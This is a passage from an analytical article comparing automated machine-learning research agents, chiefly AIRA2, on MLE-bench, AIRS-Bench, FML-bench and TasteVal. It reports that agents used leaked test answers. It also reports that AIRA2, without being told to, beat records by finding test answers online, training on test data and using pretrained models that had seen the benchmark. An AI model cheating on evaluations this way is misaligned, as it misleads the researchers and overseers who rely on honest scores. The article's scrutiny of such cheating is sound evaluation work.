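| PiEvolve | mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 80.3% | 61.3% | 24 | – |
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 68.2% | 35.1% | 12 | – |
| AIRA-dojo | o3 | 55.0% | 31.6% | 24 | – |

An entry gets the leakage flag when its developers report that the agent used leaked test answers. The maintainers list four competitions with such leaks, which together can add at most 5.3 points to the overall medal rate. The listed leaks can therefore explain only part of Disarray's 16-point lead over MLEvolve.

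Nearly every entry combines a new harness with a newer model, so it is hard to tell which one helped. Microsoft's R&D-Agent scored 22.4% with o1-preview and 35.1% with GPT-5, although the later run had half the time. Three harnesses built mainly on Gemini 3 Pro scored between 50.7% and 61.3%. Both the model and the harness seem to matter, but hardware and settings also differ between entries.

The comparison by Hambardzumyan and colleagues probably doesn't isolate the harness either. On a subset of 30 competitions, they list the 2025 agent with Gemini 3.0 Pro at a medal rate of 25.8%, less than half of MLEvolve's 57.8% with the same model. But they took their baselines from published results, and the published o3 runs would give about 27% on that mix of easy and hard competitions, so the 25.8% is probably the agent's result with o3.

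### Eight GPUs and one population

On competitions that need heavy computation, an agent that waits for each training run to finish may test only one to 20 programs a day. AIRA₂, the Meta team's follow-up agent, has eight workers that each have their own H200 GPU and share one population of programs. As soon as a worker is free, a central scheduler gives it one of these programs to modify or, 15% of the time, two to combine, without waiting for the other workers to finish.

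The central program picks parents by rank. In a population of *N* programs, the program with rank *r* (1 is the best) has this chance of selection:

p(r) = (N − r + 1)^(1/T) / Σ (N − j + 1)^(1/T), summed over all ranks j

The temperature *T* is 0.2, which makes the exponent 5, so the search is fairly close to greedy. In a population of ten, it picks the best program about 45% of the time, the second-best 27%, and the bottom five together 2%.

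AIRA₂ also replaces the single prompts of the 2025 operators with ReAct agents, in which a language model reasons, runs a command, reads the output and repeats until it submits a program. In a competition about magnetic interactions between atoms, one agent started from a program whose score had fallen after an earlier change. The agent found from the log that training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed and that the model being trained was still improving. It trained a larger model for longer and won a bronze medal, and later changes raised the result to gold. This example is hand-picked, but it illustrates how reading a log can save an idea that would be rejected on its score alone.

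With Gemini 3.1 Pro, AIRA₂ reached an average percentile rank of 81.5 after 24 hours and 83.1 after 72. The best rival in the comparison, CobraAgent, used a mix of Gemini 3.1 models and reached 72.7 after 24 hours on one GPU. AIRA₂ was at 71.7 after three hours, when it had used as much GPU time as CobraAgent used in 24, so its lead may come largely from the extra hardware. In 24 hours, CobraAgent won medals more often than AIRA₂ (78.9% against 72.2%) but won gold far less often (16.7% against 41.1%).

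To find out which parts mattered, Hambardzumyan and colleagues removed them one at a time. They used the older Gemini 3.0 Pro for these tests, so the full agent starts from a lower score:

| Percentile rank | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent, eight GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Four GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| One GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Eight GPUs, no evolution | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
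| Eight GPUs, single-turn operators | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |

The scores come from three runs per competition, with standard errors of 3.4 to 3.9 points. The losses from using one GPU or removing evolution are large enough to take seriously. The loss from single-turn operators is smaller and shrinks from 5.5 points to 2.3 over time. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that multi-step agents mainly save time, because the evolutionary loop passes program output and error messages from one attempt to the next and so eventually makes up for simpler operators.

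In the version without evolution, eight agents repeatedly wrote programs from scratch, with no memory of earlier attempts, and only the best program counted. The best score rose quickly for a few hours, then levelled off at about the score that a single GPU with evolution eventually reached. More GPUs raised the final score only when the agents could build on each other's programs.

The team also fitted a formula for the percentile rank *P* of an agent with *N* workers after *t* hours:

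P = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

With base-10 logarithms, the formula gives 73.8 for eight workers after a day, while the measured value was 71.8. The best number of workers grows with the square root of the budget in GPU-hours. By this formula, the best use of 24 GPU-hours is about four workers for six hours, and the best use of 192 is about ten workers for 19 hours. The ten-worker figure is an extrapolation, since the team tested at most eight.

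### Research tasks without a starting solution

Kaggle competitions come with years of public solutions. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether an agent can beat the best published score on each of 20 tasks taken from 17 machine learning papers, on subjects such as molecules, forecasting, language and code. The agent receives a problem, a dataset and a metric, but no starting code and no information about the best published method or score.

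Lupidi and colleagues tested 14 combinations of model and scaffold, some of them in AIRA-dojo, with one GPU for 24 hours and at least ten runs per task. Agents beat the published record on four of the 20 tasks. AIRA-dojo's greedy search did considerably better than a single attempt. It raised GPT-4o's score from 0.06 to 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the worst score any agent got and 1 is the published record. But the models were already old at the time, and the single attempt used far less computing.

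AIRA₂ later beat the best recorded results on 11 of the tasks, using eight GPUs for about 72 hours per run. Hambardzumyan and colleagues then read the code of every solution and found only six of the 11 clean. Four of those six involved predicting properties of molecules, one involved forecasting ride-share data, and one involved working out what a pronoun refers to. On one molecular property, the agent cut the error from 0.033 to 0.023 by combining and tuning known methods, as a strong Kaggle competitor would.

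The other five records depended on unfair advantages, though nobody had told the agent to cheat. On one task, it found the test answers online and used them, and on another it trained on test data. On a third, it used a pretrained model that had probably seen the benchmark. In the two milder cases, it chose models that others had already trained for a very similar task. AIRA₂'s evaluation protocol keeps the answers out of the agent's container, but this offers no protection when the same answers are on the public internet.

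### One long session against elaborate harnesses

The most direct challenge to search-based agents comes from Brilliantov and colleagues, who rebuilt common parts of these agents in one codebase and compared them on the same hardware and, in most tests, with the same open-weight model, GLM 5.2. In the simplest version, the model had to write a complete script from a description of the data, and it saw an error message if the script crashed. In another, it had a shell and access to the files, so it could inspect the data, run code and fix mistakes as it went. That access improved results more than anything else they tested.

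They then gave the coding agent 24 hours on one GPU and had it make a series of attempts under four search policies. One always continued from the latest attempt, one continued from the best, and one balanced high-scoring attempts against rarely visited ones, much like Monte Carlo tree search. The fourth started from scratch every time. No policy was significantly better than another. The largest difference, between the balancing policy and fresh starts, was 2.7 percentile points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +6.6.

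Removing the outer search altogether worked at least as well. Brilliantov and colleagues let the model work in one continuous session, with tools for submitting files, checking the remaining time and running jobs in the background. This agent, Malena, won significantly more medals than any of the four policies, although its percentile rank was no better than that of the two strongest. The researchers also compared Malena with four published harnesses, including MLEvolve but not AIRA-dojo or AIRA₂. With GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of attempts on 30 competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best of the four harnesses. With every other strong model they tried, Malena at least matched the other harnesses. MLEvolve did slightly better only with a small model, Gemma 4 31B, which suggests that weaker models still benefit from an outer program that organises their work.

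The study's intervals are often wide, so it gives stronger evidence that the single session is no worse than its rivals than that they perform equally. The researchers may also have tuned their own agent more carefully than the others, although they fixed bugs in the rival harnesses to reduce that risk. Most of the evidence is again from MLE-bench, but they also ran a second set of 40 scientific tasks. With the model Kimi K3, the single session beat the published record on 26.7% of these tasks, about the same as the rival AiScientist's 27.1%. The long session also costs more because the model rereads its whole history at every step. One run used about $12 of model time, compared with $2 for AiScientist, though the GPU cost more than either amount.

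Search policies had a small effect, while AIRA₂ performed much worse when the team removed evolution. I think these results conflict less than they seem to, because the fresh-start policy also began well and then fell behind.

At 24 hours, the gap was 2.7 points in Brilliantov and colleagues' test, which used one GPU, and 7.8 points in the AIRA₂ test, which used eight. The AIRA₂ gap grew to 10.8 points by 72 hours. Building on earlier programs may become more valuable as an agent tests more of them. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues removed evolution from AIRA₂, they also removed all sharing between attempts, and they did not try a greedy rule in its place. Their result is therefore good evidence for sharing programs between workers but weak evidence that evolutionary selection is better than a simpler rule.

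Brilliantov and colleagues tested parallel work, but their three sessions shared a single GPU. On 14 competitions, the medal rate was 55.7% for one session, 52.4% for three independent sessions, and 33.3% for three sessions that could send each other messages. AIRA₂'s workers each have their own GPU and share finished programs and scores through a database, which may be less distracting than messages.

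### A controlled test on 18 research problems

*FML-bench* is less favourable to Meta's 2025 agent. Its 18 tasks start from working research code in areas such as privacy, fairness and continual learning, and the agent has 100 steps to improve on it. Six agents used the same model (GPT-5.4), code editor and test procedure, with three runs per task. The score is the improvement over the starting code, as a fraction of the metric's range:

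| Agent | Search | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | tree search in stages | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | greedy | 0.192 |
| AIDE | greedy tree search | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | evolutionary | 0.151 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | parallel chains of attempts | 0.132 |
| AIRA | MCTS | 0.132 |

AIRA ties for last on this measure and comes last in head-to-head comparisons. Two tasks, one on privacy and one on continual learning, account for about 80% of its deficit against Autoresearch, so the averages make it seem to trail more consistently than it does. The agents also differ in their prompts and memory, so the ranking can't establish whether MCTS caused AIRA's poor results. To make the comparison fair, the researchers removed each agent's own code editor and supporting systems, and some agents may have lost more than others. AIDE's lead author also co-authored the benchmark.

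The researchers suggest that greedy search does well where small changes often help and stalls where they rarely do. They built an agent that starts greedily and branches out once its progress stops. It scored 0.208, only slightly above the leaders, on the same 18 tasks that the idea came from.

*FML-bench* also examined whether diversity helps. For each run, it counted the distinct clusters that the agent's programs formed, relative to the number of valid steps. This measure had almost no correlation with final performance (0.01). Hambardzumyan and colleagues, by contrast, credit diversity for part of AIRA₂'s success. With equal GPU time, eight workers beat one by 3.1 points at 24 GPU-hours and by 7.5 at 144, which the team attributes to a more varied population. Neither result settles whether more varied ideas would improve an agent. The AIRA₂ team did not vary diversity separately from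 the number of workers, and the *FML-bench* measure compares the structure of code, so two programs can look different while testing much the same idea.

### Measuring research work directly

Like Kaggle, the newer benchmarks supply the question and the metric, whereas researchers usually choose both and also have to decide which expensive experiments are worth running. Some evidence on everyday research work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on the company's own use of coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates of how often agents finished research tasks without human help:

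| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and the rates would be lower for research as a whole if its researchers mostly delegate work they expect agents to manage. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agents a day and OpenAI still considers humans "central to AI development".

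In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), who had both worked on MLE-bench, tried to measure how well models choose experiments separately from how well they code them. In its eight unpublished tasks, the model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent does the programming. Each run can use up to 40 hours on one H100 GPU. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

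The main measure is how much computing each side needs to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needs / GPU-hours the model needs

If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled about every 15 months since 2023. Recent models have mainly become faster at reaching a good result, with smaller gains in how much they improve on it.

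The tasks are still better defined than most research. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and the model can check its progress at any time. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop is not statistically significant. The comparison also puts the model at a disadvantage, because the experts always had the scoring method.

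Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured how much scores varied between repeated runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. An agent that rarely does this can easily mistake a lucky score for progress, as the 2025 agents often did when they chose what to submit.

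Jaffe and Sherburn had another model sort 540 of the submissions by originality. Most either tuned a known method or combined several, a few changed a component, and none introduced a new method. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the reason may be the 40-hour optimisation tasks as much as the models.

TasteVal doesn't test the choice of research problems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. The test used only 92 pairs, so the model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The benchmark also treats the researchers' preferences as correct, without checking which proposals led to useful results.
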